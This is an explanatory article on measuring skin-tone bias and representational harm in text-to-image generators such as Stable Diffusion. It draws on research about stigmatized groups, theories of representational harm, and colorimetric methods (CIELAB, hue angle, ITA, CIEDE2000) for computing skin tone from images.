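# Skin-tone bias in text-to-image generators: how representational harm to stigmatized identities is measured

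## Image generators, stigma and skin tone

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. For example, a user might request a photo of a person who has psoriasis, a chronic disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. People of every skin tone get psoriasis, and the prompt does not specify one, but any skin in the picture must have some tone. The same is true of a prompt for a person who is homeless, or who has HIV or a criminal record.

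In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) ran the psoriasis prompt and prompts for many other devalued traits through three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators. They added "neutral background" and "daylight" to every prompt because surrounding colors and lighting change how skin looks. For comparison, they used a control prompt that was identical except that it described only "a person".

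Earlier studies of skin tone in generated images mostly used other prompts. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Seven looked at the skin tone a model produces when the prompt specifies none, which the survey calls default generation. Eight looked at occupations and five at personal characteristics such as "poor" or "a criminal", but hardly any looked at illness or disability.

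### How a generator makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a kind of generator that makes images by removing noise. Its developers trained version 1.5, the oldest of the three that Wilson and colleagues tested, on LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned images from the internet. In training, a program takes an image and mixes random noise into it. In the standard form of the method the mixture is

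x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number between 1 and 0 that sets how much of the original survives at noise level t. A neural network receives the noisy image x_t along with the caption and estimates ε. Training adjusts the network so that the squared error of this estimate becomes as small as possible, over a very large number of images and noise levels. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, which saves computation, and a separate decoder turns the result back into pixels.)

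A text encoder converts the caption into vectors, which the network takes as input. In version 1.5, this encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to give matching texts and pictures similar vectors. Stable Diffusion XL, the largest of the three versions, uses two text encoders and has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with roughly 860 million in version 1.5.

The program starts from random noise. The network estimates the noise, given the encoded prompt, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. After a few dozen repetitions, an image remains. Skin tone emerges along with everything else in the image, without any person or part of the program choosing it separately. The images that accompanied similar words in the training data influence the result. If most photos with "homeless" in the caption showed people of a certain complexion, the estimates will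 tend toward that complexion, even if no caption mentioned it.

Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a single picture is weak evidence about the generator. Wilson and colleagues therefore made 50 images per prompt with each version. If skin lightness in single images has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 50 images has a standard error of 10/√50, or about 1.4 points. A difference of 5 points between two prompts would then stand out, but a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance. More images would make the average more precise, but they would not show whether a slightly different wording of the prompt gives the same result.

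### Stigma and the list of 93

The sociologist Erving Goffman, who began the formal study of stigma in 1963, described it as a mark that reduces someone in the minds of others to "a tainted, discounted one". Later sociologists narrowed the definition because many traits are disliked by somebody. As Pachankis and Wang explain in *The Conceptualizations, Causes, and Consequences of Stigma*, people with a stigmatized trait must not only be labeled and stereotyped but also have less power than others. This definition still covers many people, since old age and obesity both qualify.

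Psychologists have often studied one stigma at a time, which makes it hard to compare stigmas or to judge their combined effect. Pachankis, Hatzenbuehler and colleagues (2018), in *The Burden of Stigma on Health and Well-Being*, set out to cover them together and classified 93. Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023), in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, describe how the list came about: the team reviewed earlier research on stigma and surveyed psychologists and members of the public about each condition. Experts and lay people rated the 93 stigmas on six dimensions, which Edward Jones and colleagues had proposed in 1984:

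- **Concealability:** how visible the stigma is to others.
- **Course:** how far it persists over time.
- **Disruptiveness:** how much it interferes with smooth social interaction.
- **Aesthetics:** its potential to evoke disgust.
- **Origin:** how far people believe that its onset was under the person's control.
- **Peril:** how much of a threat, including contagion, people see in it.

The concealability scale runs from 0, for a stigma a person can hide completely in casual interaction, to 6, for one a person can never hide. Despite the scale's name, a high score means a visible stigma.

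The team derived five clusters from the ratings. *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025) gives an example of each: autism ("awkward"), a criminal record ("threatening"), old age ("sociodemographic"), being Jewish ("innocuous persistent") and obesity ("unappealing persistent"). The labels summarize raters' perceptions and are not judgments of the people concerned.

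Mei and colleagues sorted the list by subject into twelve categories. The table shows each category and the number of entries Wilson and colleagues report for it.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 20 | HIV, lung cancer, type 2 diabetes, alcohol dependency |
| Physical traits | 12 | facial scars, old age, multiple tattoos |
| Disability | 11 | blindness, autism, psoriasis, infertility |
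| Ethnicity | 7 | Native American, South Asian, multiracial |
| Mental illness | 6 | depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Drug use | 5 | smoking cigarettes, injection drug use |
| Religion | 4 | Muslim, Jewish, atheist, fundamentalist Christian |
| Profession | 3 | manual work, service work |
| Sexuality | 3 | asexual, intersex, lesbian/gay/bisexual |
| Education | 1 | less than a high school education |
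| Socioeconomic status | 1 | working class or poor |
| Other | 20 | homeless, criminal record, divorced, transgender, undocumented immigrant |

Concealability affects how to interpret differences between generated pictures. A photo of a person with genital herpes or a criminal record normally shows no sign of either. If the pictures generated for such a prompt differ from those for the control prompt in clothing, age or skin tone, the difference probably comes from associations in the training data. For the seven ethnic entries, some difference in skin tone is expected, because a prompt for a South Asian person, for example, carries some information about likely skin tone. The range of tones in those pictures is more interesting than the shift away from the control prompt.

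The list of 93 stigmas reflects American society. It includes living in a trailer park and being a documented immigrant, and the raters were Americans judging how Americans see these traits. Stigma varies between societies, so an experiment with this list tests a generator against American stigmas, although people all over the world use Stable Diffusion.

Some of the list's wording is outdated. It has "mental retardation" where clinicians now write "intellectual disability", and one entry reads "unattractive (i.e., facial features)". The wording matters because the generator's text encoder works on the words themselves, so an outdated or insulting term may produce different images from the current one. Other entries use phrases that few people would put under a photo, such as Wilson and colleagues' prompt for a person who "does injection drug use". Results for these entries reflect the phrasing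 as well as the group.

A group's being on the list also does not determine how much stigma affects a particular member. Flöther and Degner (2026), in *Understanding stigma consciousness*, surveyed 3,969 members of 18 stigmatized groups in the United States about how much they expect others to stereotype them. The answers varied much more between individuals than between groups.

### Earlier tests with text

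Researchers used the list on language models before anyone used it on images. Mei and colleagues tested six masked language models, which fill in a missing word. They gave the models sentences about social contact, such as one about renting a room to someone who has depression, and left the evaluative word blank. The models were on average 20 percent more likely to fill the blank with a negative word when the sentence included a stigmatized condition than when it included one of 29 non-stigmatized conditions.

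*SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023) turned the list into 10,360 yes-or-no questions about everyday situations, such as whether to hire a candidate with a given stigma. Two open models gave the biased answer 45 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the model and the method of generating text. Bias was highest for stigmas related to sex and drugs, and lower for those that refer directly to race or gender. Gueorguieva and Caliskan later found a similar split in three newer but still small models, which gave biased answers 60 percent of the time for the "threatening" cluster and 11 percent for the "sociodemographic" one. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed most of this bias, which is a good reason to use the whole list for images too.

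Two details of the SocialStigmaQA experiment also apply to images. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, could move the share of biased answers by more than 10 percentage points. SocialStigmaQA also asked every question with the stigma left out. In one setting, on questions where "yes" was the biased answer, the model Flan-T5 answered yes 49 percent of the time when the question mentioned a stigma and 36 percent of the time when it didn't. Only the 13-point difference can be due to the stigma, since the rest is a general tendency to answer yes. Tests of image generators need the same kind of baseline, because a generator may show people with psoriasis as light-skinned only because it shows nearly everyone that way.

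### Skin tone, race and colorism

Skin tone is a physical feature that a researcher can estimate from a well-lit photo, while race is a social classification based on ancestry, law and custom as well as looks. The two correspond only loosely. Wilson and colleagues point out that skin tones vary widely within every racial group and that no tone belongs to one group alone. Under the American "one-drop rule", a person with any Black ancestry was counted as Black, however light their skin. Social scientists call this kind of assignment to the lower-status group hypodescent.

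Wilson and colleagues measure skin tone and do not sort the generated people into races, because a generated person has no ancestry and cannot say how they identify, so there is no fact about their race to recover. However, measuring color alone cannot capture which race viewers think they see, and much of how they interpret a picture may depend on that. Viewers use skin tone as a strong cue to race, but they also use hair and facial features.

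Colorism is prejudice or discrimination based on skin tone, and it occurs within racial groups as well as between them. Two members of the same family can be treated differently because one is darker. Lightness is the most familiar factor, but perhaps not the only one. Wilson and colleagues cite Branigan and colleagues (2023), who found that people also notice how red or yellow skin is, and that people with yellower skin are more likely to experience discrimination.

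The list of 93 stigmas has no entry for dark skin, though it would fit the definition of a stigma. On the six dimensions, it would presumably land close to the ethnic groups. Pachankis and Wang report that raters saw being Latino, South Asian or Middle Eastern as highly visible, lasting, not dangerous and not of the person's own making. In one study that they review, people with HIV who had visible symptoms reported more stigmatizing experiences and more distress than those without. In another, children with facial scars were less well adjusted than children with congenital heart disease, although the heart disease limited what children could do more than the scars did. Concealing a stigma can have harmful effects, including isolation, but it also lets a person avoid some mistreatment, and skin tone is very hard to conceal.

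Pachankis and Wang cite two meta-analyses, covering many stigmatized identities, that link everyday discrimination to depression, poor sleep and chronic conditions such as hypertension. They also report substantial disparities in employment, housing and access to health care for several stigmatized groups, including racial and ethnic minorities. For skin color specifically, Wilson and colleagues cite Keyes, Small and Nikolova (2020) for a link with both health and economic outcomes. It is hard to say how much of such a link is due to color itself, because skin color is correlated with race and class. All of this evidence concerns how people treat one another, so it cannot show that images linking dark skin to poverty or crime add to the existing problem, though it makes that plausible.

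Images are also harder to mark as biased than the answers in the text experiments. SocialStigmaQA could count a "no" to hiring someone as biased, but a single image can only occasionally be judged wrong, as when it contradicts history. In 2024 the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot depicted German soldiers of 1943 with dark skin, which was plainly wrong, and Google then suspended image generation in the chatbot. No skin tone is wrong for a person with psoriasis, so any fault has to lie in the pattern across many pictures, and judging that pattern depends on the comparison used. Pictures of people with a criminal record might be darker than those for the control prompt and yet lighter than the actual population with a record. They might match both on average and still all show nearly the same complexion. Viewers might not notice any of these patterns. It is therefore not obvious what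 one must measure before saying that such images harm a group.

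## What counts as representational harm

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning usually distinguish two ways a system can harm a social group, a distinction that Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach drew in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies members of a group an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or an apartment. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that affects what people believe about it, and therefore its standing in society. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls", although nobody lost a job or a loan because of those results.

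A decision can cause representational harm without denying anyone a resource. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe an applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but who still gets the loan. The applicant may think less of themself because of the rating.

Image generators rarely allocate resources or opportunities, so the case against a generator that depicts "a person who is homeless" as a dark-skinned man has to be mainly about representation. Another possible complaint is that a system works worse for some groups than for others, which Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) call a quality-of-service harm in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. For example, a user might need ten attempts to get a picture of a dark-skinned bride.

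Blodgett and colleagues (2020) say a system causes representational harm when it portrays some groups more negatively than others, treats them as inferior or ignores their existence, a definition many later papers quote. They also found that researchers who measured bias in language systems often didn't make clear why the bias they measured was wrong. Katzman and colleagues make the same criticism of work on images. They argue that systems cause representational harm when they help to reproduce harmful social hierarchies by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to a low position. On this account, the harm is to a group's standing, and so to all its members. This suits generated images, because the person in the picture does not exist and cannot be harmed.

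### Types of representational harm

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to a photo. They name four types of representational harm and add a fifth concern, the denial of self-identification. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harm, found 14 kinds of representational harm, and judged that these matched an earlier version of the same list. The types are therefore fairly well established, although they need some adjustment for generated images.

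Stereotyping means spreading an over-generalized belief about a group that helps keep the group in a low position. Software that tags photos of female doctors *nurse* stereotypes by making an error, but accurate tags can stereotype too. If software mostly tags men with their professions and women with their looks, every tag may be accurate and the pattern still suggests that looks are what matters about women. Skin-tone stereotyping in generated images also works through patterns rather than errors. Wilson and colleagues cite Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who found that a generator associated "a poor person" with dark skin. No single picture of a poor, dark-skinned person is false, but a generator that produces little else suggests both that dark-skinned people are poor and that poor people are dark-skinned.

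To demean a group is to suggest that its members deserve less respect. Image-tagging software, for example, might apply the word "beautiful" less often to photos of one racial group than to photos of others. Tiku and Yu Chen (2024) reported something similar for three image generators, where only 9 percent of the pictures for "a beautiful woman" showed dark skin. That figure needs to be compared with the result for "a woman". If that was also 9 percent, the word "beautiful" made no difference, and the problem would be erasure.

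In image tagging, erasure means failing to recognize a group or the things that belong to it, as when software does not tag a woman in a hijab as a person. Shelby and colleagues extend the term to any system in which a group is systematically absent or under-represented. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 tend to give faces light skin by default, which fits this broader meaning. Erasure can also affect part of a stigmatized group. If every generated person with depression has light skin, dark-skinned people with depression are erased, even though no picture portrays them negatively.

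Reifying a group means treating a social category as if it were natural and fixed. A generator does this if it gives nearly the same complexion to everyone it depicts as Native American, because that suggests people can tell ethnicity from skin tone. Wilson and colleagues interpret the uniform skin tones they found for racial and ethnic identities as reification.

Software denies people self-identification when it puts them into categories without their knowledge or consent. Katzman and colleagues count this as a harm to individuals that can lead to any of the four group harms if it happens systematically. This concept is hard to apply to generated pictures because the person depicted has no identity of their own. The closest case is probably a user who wants a picture of herself, such as a light-skinned Black woman who describes herself in a prompt as "a Black woman with psoriasis" and gets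 only dark-skinned figures.

Avoiding one type of harm can cause another. Katzman and colleagues note that equalizing the tags for different groups removes a stereotype but can also hide how much group membership affects people's lives, a form of erasure. A generator that showed homeless people with the same range of skin tones as everyone else would no longer link homelessness to dark skin, but in a country where discrimination has made homelessness more common among dark-skinned people, it would also hide that fact.

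The four types of representational harm do not correspond to particular measurements. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing tests into five approaches: looking for specific unacceptable outputs, comparing the distribution of outputs across groups, comparing accuracy across groups, changing one feature of the input to see what else changes, and examining the inside of the model. Any of the five can be used to measure any of the four harms. An experiment with a control prompt combines two of them, since it changes one phrase and then compares the two sets of pictures. If the pictures for "a person who has a criminal record" show darker skin than the control pictures, that could be stereotyping, demeaning or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the measurement alone. Katzman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which harm they mean to measure.

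### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

Researchers can't observe a stereotype directly, as they can the color of a pixel. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) call the types of representational harm theoretical constructs, meaning concepts that one can only infer from something else. Social scientists study constructs through measurement modeling. They define the concept precisely, choose an observable stand-in for it, and take measurements. They then test whether the stand-in tracks the concept (validity) and gives similar results when repeated (reliability).

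The definition of representational harm can largely determine the result. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) defines the harm in language models as the systematic association of marginalized groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. If the same definition applied to images, a consistent link between dark skin and "criminal" would itself be the harm, and measuring skin color would come close to proving it. Under Katzman and colleagues' definition, the link is harmful only if it helps keep a group subordinate, which measuring skin color cannot show.

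Wang and colleagues applied the whole procedure to image captioning, in which software writes one sentence about a photo. They ran a leading captioning system on two sets of photos, including 17,360 from the COCO dataset. They used several indirect measures of each harm because they expected any single one to miss part of it.

One stand-in for stereotyping was a word that the photo did not support. If a caption mentions a gun that is not in the photo of a Black man, a stereotype probably supplied it. The team compared the captions with labels that people had given the same photos and found at least one unsupported word in 65 percent of them. They treated this as an upper bound and not as the rate of stereotyping, because many of the apparent errors came from the method itself. For instance, the dictionary they used classed "street" as a more specific word than "road", so a caption could fail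 for saying "street". To find the errors that deserved a closer look, they calculated for each word w and social group g

P(g, w) − P(g) · P(w)

A word's association score for a group is zero if the two occur together only as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. The team kept words that scored above 0.005 for some group and ranked them by how often the software wrongly used them. A person still had to judge whether a stereotype explained each case.

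Another stand-in for representational harm was a difference between groups in the objects that captions correctly mention. After controlling for the size and position of everything in the photo, the team found that captions mentioned ties less often if the main person was a woman. They also found differences between people with darker and lighter skin for 20 types of object. But they had started from the 500 most common types, and chance alone could produce about 20 differences at the 95 percent confidence level.

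The results for demeaning words were just as sensitive to the method, because many words have both an insulting and a harmless meaning. The team's best estimate was that none of the software's captions for COCO contained a demeaning word, but the upper bound was 977 captions. The team also checked whether captions left people out. The rate of omission differed by 1.1 percentage points between people with darker and lighter skin, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the true difference may be zero. In captions written by people, the difference was 0.03 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the software may be amplifying the harm, but the evidence is weak because neither difference is statistically significant.

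Studies of image generators can follow Wang and colleagues in using several proxies and reporting where an assumption failed. However, they cannot use the test for unsupported words, which checks each caption against a photo, because a prompt that doesn't specify skin tone provides no comparable reference for checking the generated image.

Careful measurements may still be of little use to the people who test commercial products. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 of them, all of whom worked on language systems. No more than one or two used any given published dataset or tool. Every participant had rejected some because they did not fit the product, and many doubted that the tools measured what their designers said they did. One participant asked about a bias score, "when will this number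 become problematic?" Similarly, a company that learns that its image generator depicts people with HIV as 4 points darker than the control would want to know how other generators compare and whether 4 points matters. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish typical results for known datasets, which would help the company compare generators but not decide whether the difference matters. They got only one interview from cold emails to 73 people, so their interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are.

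### Where the harm lies

A sound measurement might show that a generator gives people with a criminal record darker skin than the control. That pattern could itself be the harm, or only a possible cause of harm.

According to Chien and Danks, most published definitions focus on observable behavior, such as discrimination, derogatory language or violence. If harm consists of behavior, a skin-tone study needs human participants. Researchers would have to show the darker pictures to some people and the control pictures to others, then test whether the two groups treat real people differently, for instance when choosing a tenant.

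Chien and Danks argue that this is too narrow. They treat behavior as evidence of harm, and define the harm itself as a change in a person's beliefs, attention, feelings or emotions that could lead to physical, psychological or social damage. The same behavior can have different mental causes, and a person can suffer without anyone else doing anything. They list psychological questionnaires that could detect such changes, including one on whether people identify themselves as having a mental illness, which a skin-tone study could use. If pictures of depression show only light-skinned people, dark-skinned viewers with symptoms might become less likely to recognize their condition and seek help. To find out, researchers would have to question these viewers before and after they saw the pictures, and perhaps follow them for years. Chien and Danks acknowledge that it would be very hard to trace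 a lasting change to one system.

Chien and Danks also object to treating an association in a system's output as harm in itself, because it may only reflect an existing inequality. Researchers often leave it unclear whether they think the system also makes the inequality worse. For example, if a generator gives "a poor person" darker skin, that could show what it learned from its training data without showing any effect on society. Chien and Danks add that an association can be legitimate. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and could help in designing better policy. That argument is weaker for pictures, because a credit model has to make accurate predictions about real applicants, while a picture of an imaginary person with lung cancer usually isn't a prediction about anyone.

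The label "behaviorist" does not suit all the work that Chien and Danks criticize. Katzman and colleagues, for example, examine the behavior of software but define the harm by its effect on beliefs and on a group's standing. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to clear up this kind of confusion by separating a system's behavior from the effects of that behavior.

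Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system does from the effects of doing it. They borrow the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who analyzed what people do by speaking. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and one effect may be that another person passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does, like making the request. In their account, the representational harm is an effect: the output further entrenches a harmful hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status and resources than others. They hold that this happens at the moment of output, because producing a representation that involves such a hierarchy already reinforces it. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings are further effects, which may come immediately or later.

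In this scheme, everything on Chien and Danks's list is an effect, so the two accounts are partly compatible. They differ over what is enough for harm. For Corvi and colleagues, a system can do representational harm even if no researcher can detect a change in anyone's mind. This is practical because a researcher can assess the output without following viewers for years. The drawback is that if entrenchment follows from the output almost by definition, no later observation of society could show that it did not occur.

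Corvi and colleagues wrote about language and left other media to future work, though they expect their theory can be adapted. The separation of outputs from effects and their treatment of meaning both apply to pictures unchanged. Because a program has no intentions, they base the meaning of its output on how a person interprets it, and people interpret pictures too. Their definition of stereotyping is partly usable. It requires presenting the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, which researchers can calculate from skin tones. It also requires presenting the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership, which is harder to find in a picture.

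The main difficulty is explaining how a single image can stereotype. One of Corvi and colleagues' examples, "Gay men are not very masculine", is a stereotype because it is about gay men in general. A picture of a dark-skinned man with a criminal record is about only that man. The generalization appears only across many pictures, which a researcher can compare but an ordinary user may never see together. Corvi and colleagues' theory covers particular outputs, not distributions of them. Extending it would require explaining either how each unremarkable picture slightly entrenches a hierarchy or how a set of pictures that no user has seen as a whole can count as one act. The first option looks more promising, since many users will between them see the whole pattern.

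On this view, researchers studying skin tone would have to identify the hierarchy involved, show that the pictures stereotype, demean or erase a group within it, and explain how that disempowers the group. Showing that a picture brings race to mind is not enough. Corvi and colleagues say that a question about where the local gay community meets brings a hierarchy to mind without entrenching it. The researchers would need to test viewers only if they also claimed that the pictures affected viewers' beliefs or feelings.

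Wilson and colleagues provide part of this evidence by measuring skin tone. They also estimate whether people could see the differences in color, and write that the loss of visible variety "directly translates to societal harm". None of the three views supports that inference, because a viewer can notice that two complexions differ, or that several look alike, without thinking less of the people who have them.

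## Computing skin tone from the pixels of an image

Wilson and colleagues measured skin tone with a method from *Beyond Skin Tone* by Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), who designed it for photos of real faces. A program computes two numbers from a picture, one for how light the skin is and one for how red or yellow it is. The result does not depend on a person's judgment of which category a face belongs to, but it can change with the lighting, makeup and which pixels the program identifies as skin.

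### From a face to two numbers

The program starts with a mask that marks which pixels of the picture are skin. A person can draw the mask, or a neural network can predict it. The program then converts only the skin pixels from RGB, the format in which image files store color, to CIELAB, a color space that approximates human perception. This gives each skin pixel a lightness L* and a hue angle h*.

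The program sorts these pixels into five groups so that it can leave out dark areas, such as the shadow under the nose and the stubble on the chin, which a plain average would include. It uses k-means, an algorithm that assigns each pixel to the nearest group center, recalculates the centers and repeats. Within each group, the program takes the most common L* and the most common h*. It then discards the two darkest groups and averages the other three, giving larger groups more weight. Thong and colleagues chose five groups because painters often simplify a picture into five levels of light and dark. An earlier version of the method, by Merler and colleagues, needed to locate landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, but grouping pixels by color also works on a face seen from the side.

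Discarding the dark groups can raise the measured lightness considerably. Suppose the five groups on a face have L* values of 70, 62, 55, 40 and 25, and contain 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent of the skin pixels. The average of all five is about 58, while the average of the three lightest is about 63. Because the rule removes shadows but keeps shine, a glossy forehead also makes the measured skin lighter.

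Wilson and colleagues follow the same procedure but describe it in a caption as averaging the three *largest* groups. In the example above, these are also the three lightest. On a face half in shadow, the largest groups might not be the lightest, and including a large dark group would make the measured skin tone darker.

### Why RGB distances mislead

An RGB pixel stores red, green and blue as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255. The distance between two RGB colors is a poor guide to how different they look. For example, adding 20 to all three values of a tan skin color (200, 150, 120) gives a lighter tan at an RGB distance of √(20² + 20² + 20²), or about 34.6. Adding 20 to the green value alone shifts the tan toward khaki, at a distance of only 20. In CIELAB, the khaki is farther from the original color than the lighter tan is, at about 14 units compared with about 7.

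The International Commission on Illumination introduced CIELAB in 1976. To convert a pixel, a program first calculates three quantities, X, Y and Z, which reflect how the eye responds to light. It divides each by its value for white (X_n, Y_n and Z_n). For all but very dark colors, the formulas are then

L* = 116 · ∛(Y/Y_n) − 16

a* = 500 · (∛(X/X_n) − ∛(Y/Y_n))

b* = 200 · (∛(Y/Y_n) − ∛(Z/Z_n))

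Y stands for the amount of light, and its cube root is used because people notice a small increase in light more easily in a dark color than in a bright one. L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The "white" in these formulas is normally a fixed standard rather than the light in the picture, so skin under a yellowish lamp gets a higher b*, even if a viewer would attribute the yellow to the lamp.

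### Hue angle and individual typology angle

The hue angle combines the two color axes:

h* = arctan(b*/a*)

For skin, it normally lies between 0° and 90°, with redder skin at the lower end and yellower skin at the upper end. Dermatologists and cosmetics researchers had used it for years, but Thong and colleagues knew of no earlier use in tests of whether software treats people fairly. Those tests had concentrated on light and dark, often with another measure, the individual typology angle:

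ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*)

A higher ITA means lighter skin. Chardon and colleagues devised it in 1991 to describe how white people's skin tans, and they acknowledged that it would need a* to represent other populations better. The formula omits a*, so it does not account for redness.

A face with L* 58, a* 12 and b* 18 has a hue angle of arctan(18/12), or 56.3°, and an ITA of arctan(8/18), or 24.0°. If the person blushed and a* rose to 18 while L* and b* stayed the same, the hue angle would fall to 45° but the ITA would still be 24.0°.

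ITA also mixes lightness with yellowness. If b* were 12 instead of 18, the face would be equally light, but its ITA would rise to 33.7°, crossing the 28° border that researchers often use to separate dark skin from light. Thong and colleagues therefore measure lightness with L* alone and use b* only in their other measure.

### The cut-offs for light, dark, red and yellow

To count faces, Thong and colleagues divide each scale in two. They classify skin as light if its L* is above 60 and dark otherwise, and as yellow if its hue angle is above 55° and red otherwise. The example face falls just inside the dark and yellow categories.

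Both cut-offs come from *Research Techniques Made Simple* (Ly, Dyer and colleagues, 2020), an article about measuring skin color with instruments. They may not suit photos, where the camera, the scene and often editing also affect the recorded color. "Dark" also covers more people here than in ordinary speech. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed instrument readings in which Caucasian participants had an average L* of 61.2, barely on the light side.

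Thong and colleagues tested how much lighting affects their measurements, using portraits that a neural network had relit from different directions and at different strengths. L* differed from the original photo by up to 6 points, while the hue angle stayed stable. A rise of 6 points would take the example face from 58 to 64, changing its classification from dark to light, with the hue angle still at 56.3°. Its ITA would also cross a category boundary, rising from 24.0° to 37.9°.

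The test changed the direction and strength of the light but not its color, so the result for hue may not hold under a warm lamp or a photo filter, which could shift a* and b*. The hue cut-off can also be as sensitive to small changes as the lightness cut-off. If the example face had an a* of 13 instead of 12, its hue angle would be 54.2°, and it would count as red.

Averages are safer than counts because a change in one face has little effect on them. In a set of 50 images, a face whose value changes from 58 to 64 raises the average by only 0.12. Averaging also mostly cancels out random differences in lighting. But a generator might light the people in one prompt differently from those in another, and generating more images would not correct for that.

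### What the hue angle revealed

Thong and colleagues applied their method to CelebAMask-HQ, which has 30,000 photos of celebrities, and FFHQ, which has 70,000 photos from the internet. Developers often use both collections to train and test face software. Thong and colleagues also measured 10,000 faces from each of two generators trained on FFHQ, StyleGAN3 and P2. StyleGAN3 is a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. P2 is a diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group.

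| Faces | Light red | Light yellow | Dark red | Dark yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ | 47.0 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| FFHQ | 52.8 | 13.4 | 29.1 | 4.7 |
| StyleGAN3, trained on FFHQ | 53.1 | 13.5 | 28.7 | 4.8 |
| P2, trained on FFHQ | 53.3 | 12.0 | 30.1 | 4.6 |

FFHQ is more balanced than CelebAMask-HQ in skin lightness, with 34 percent of its faces dark, compared with 26 percent in CelebAMask-HQ. But FFHQ is unbalanced in skin hue. Only 18 percent of its faces are yellow, and fewer than 1 in 20 are both dark and yellow.

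Both generators reproduced this skew closely. Thong and colleagues write that P2 slightly amplified it, which is true of hue but not of lightness. The share of yellow faces fell from 18.1 to 16.6 percent, more than chance would explain in 10,000 images, but P2 made a slightly larger share of dark faces than its training data contained. The experiment shows that a generator can copy the mix of skin tones in its training photos. Because neither generator takes a prompt, the experiment cannot show what happens when a word such as "homeless" selects part of that mix.

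The team also examined the Chicago Face Database, a set of 739 portraits taken under controlled conditions, whose subjects reported their own ethnicity. Lightness was enough to separate Black from White participants, which may explain why earlier researchers measured nothing else, but it worked less well for other groups. White and Latino participants were about as light as most Asian participants but varied more in hue, while Asian participants were mostly toward the yellow end of the hue range. A company that checked only lightness could cover the whole lightness scale with photos of Black and White people and consider its collection diverse.

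Skin hue also affected how software treated people. Thong and colleagues gave Twitter's image-cropping software 22,500 pairs of portraits from the Chicago database and recorded which face it kept in each pair. They used the results to calculate a rating for each face, much as chess players are rated from their games. The average ratings implied a 61 percent chance that the software would keep a light face over a dark one, and a 58 percent chance that it would keep a red face over a yellow one.

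In another test, a generator made faces redder without changing L*. Microsoft's face software correctly recognized 81 percent of the unsmiling faces as unsmiling before the change. Afterward, it recognized only 70 percent and classified more of the others as smiling. Measuring only lightness would not have revealed this effect. However, the test did not measure how human viewers respond to hue, and the generator sometimes changed other things, such as the background or gaze direction.

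### Color difference and the threshold of 5

L* and h* describe one face at a time. To say how different two skin tones are, researchers use a color difference, ΔE. In its simplest form, it is the straight-line distance in CIELAB:

ΔE*ab = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

CIELAB's designers meant equal distances to look equally different, and Wilson and colleagues describe the space as perceptually uniform. It is only approximately so. People are less sensitive to a change in an intense color than to the same change in a grayish one, for instance. Later formulas correct for this, and Wilson and colleagues use the one known as CIEDE2000:

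ΔE₀₀ = √[ (ΔL′/(k_L·S_L))² + (ΔC′/(k_C·S_C))² + (ΔH′/(k_H·S_H))² + R_T · (ΔC′/(k_C·S_C)) · (ΔH′/(k_H·S_H)) ]

Here ΔL′ is the difference in lightness, ΔC′ the difference in chroma (how intense the color is) and ΔH′ the difference in hue. The S terms scale each difference according to the colors being compared. For skin like that of the example face, S_C is about 2, so a difference in chroma counts about half as much as in the simple formula. The k terms allow for viewing conditions and are normally 1. R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. ΔE₀₀ is 0 for identical colors and 100 for black and white.

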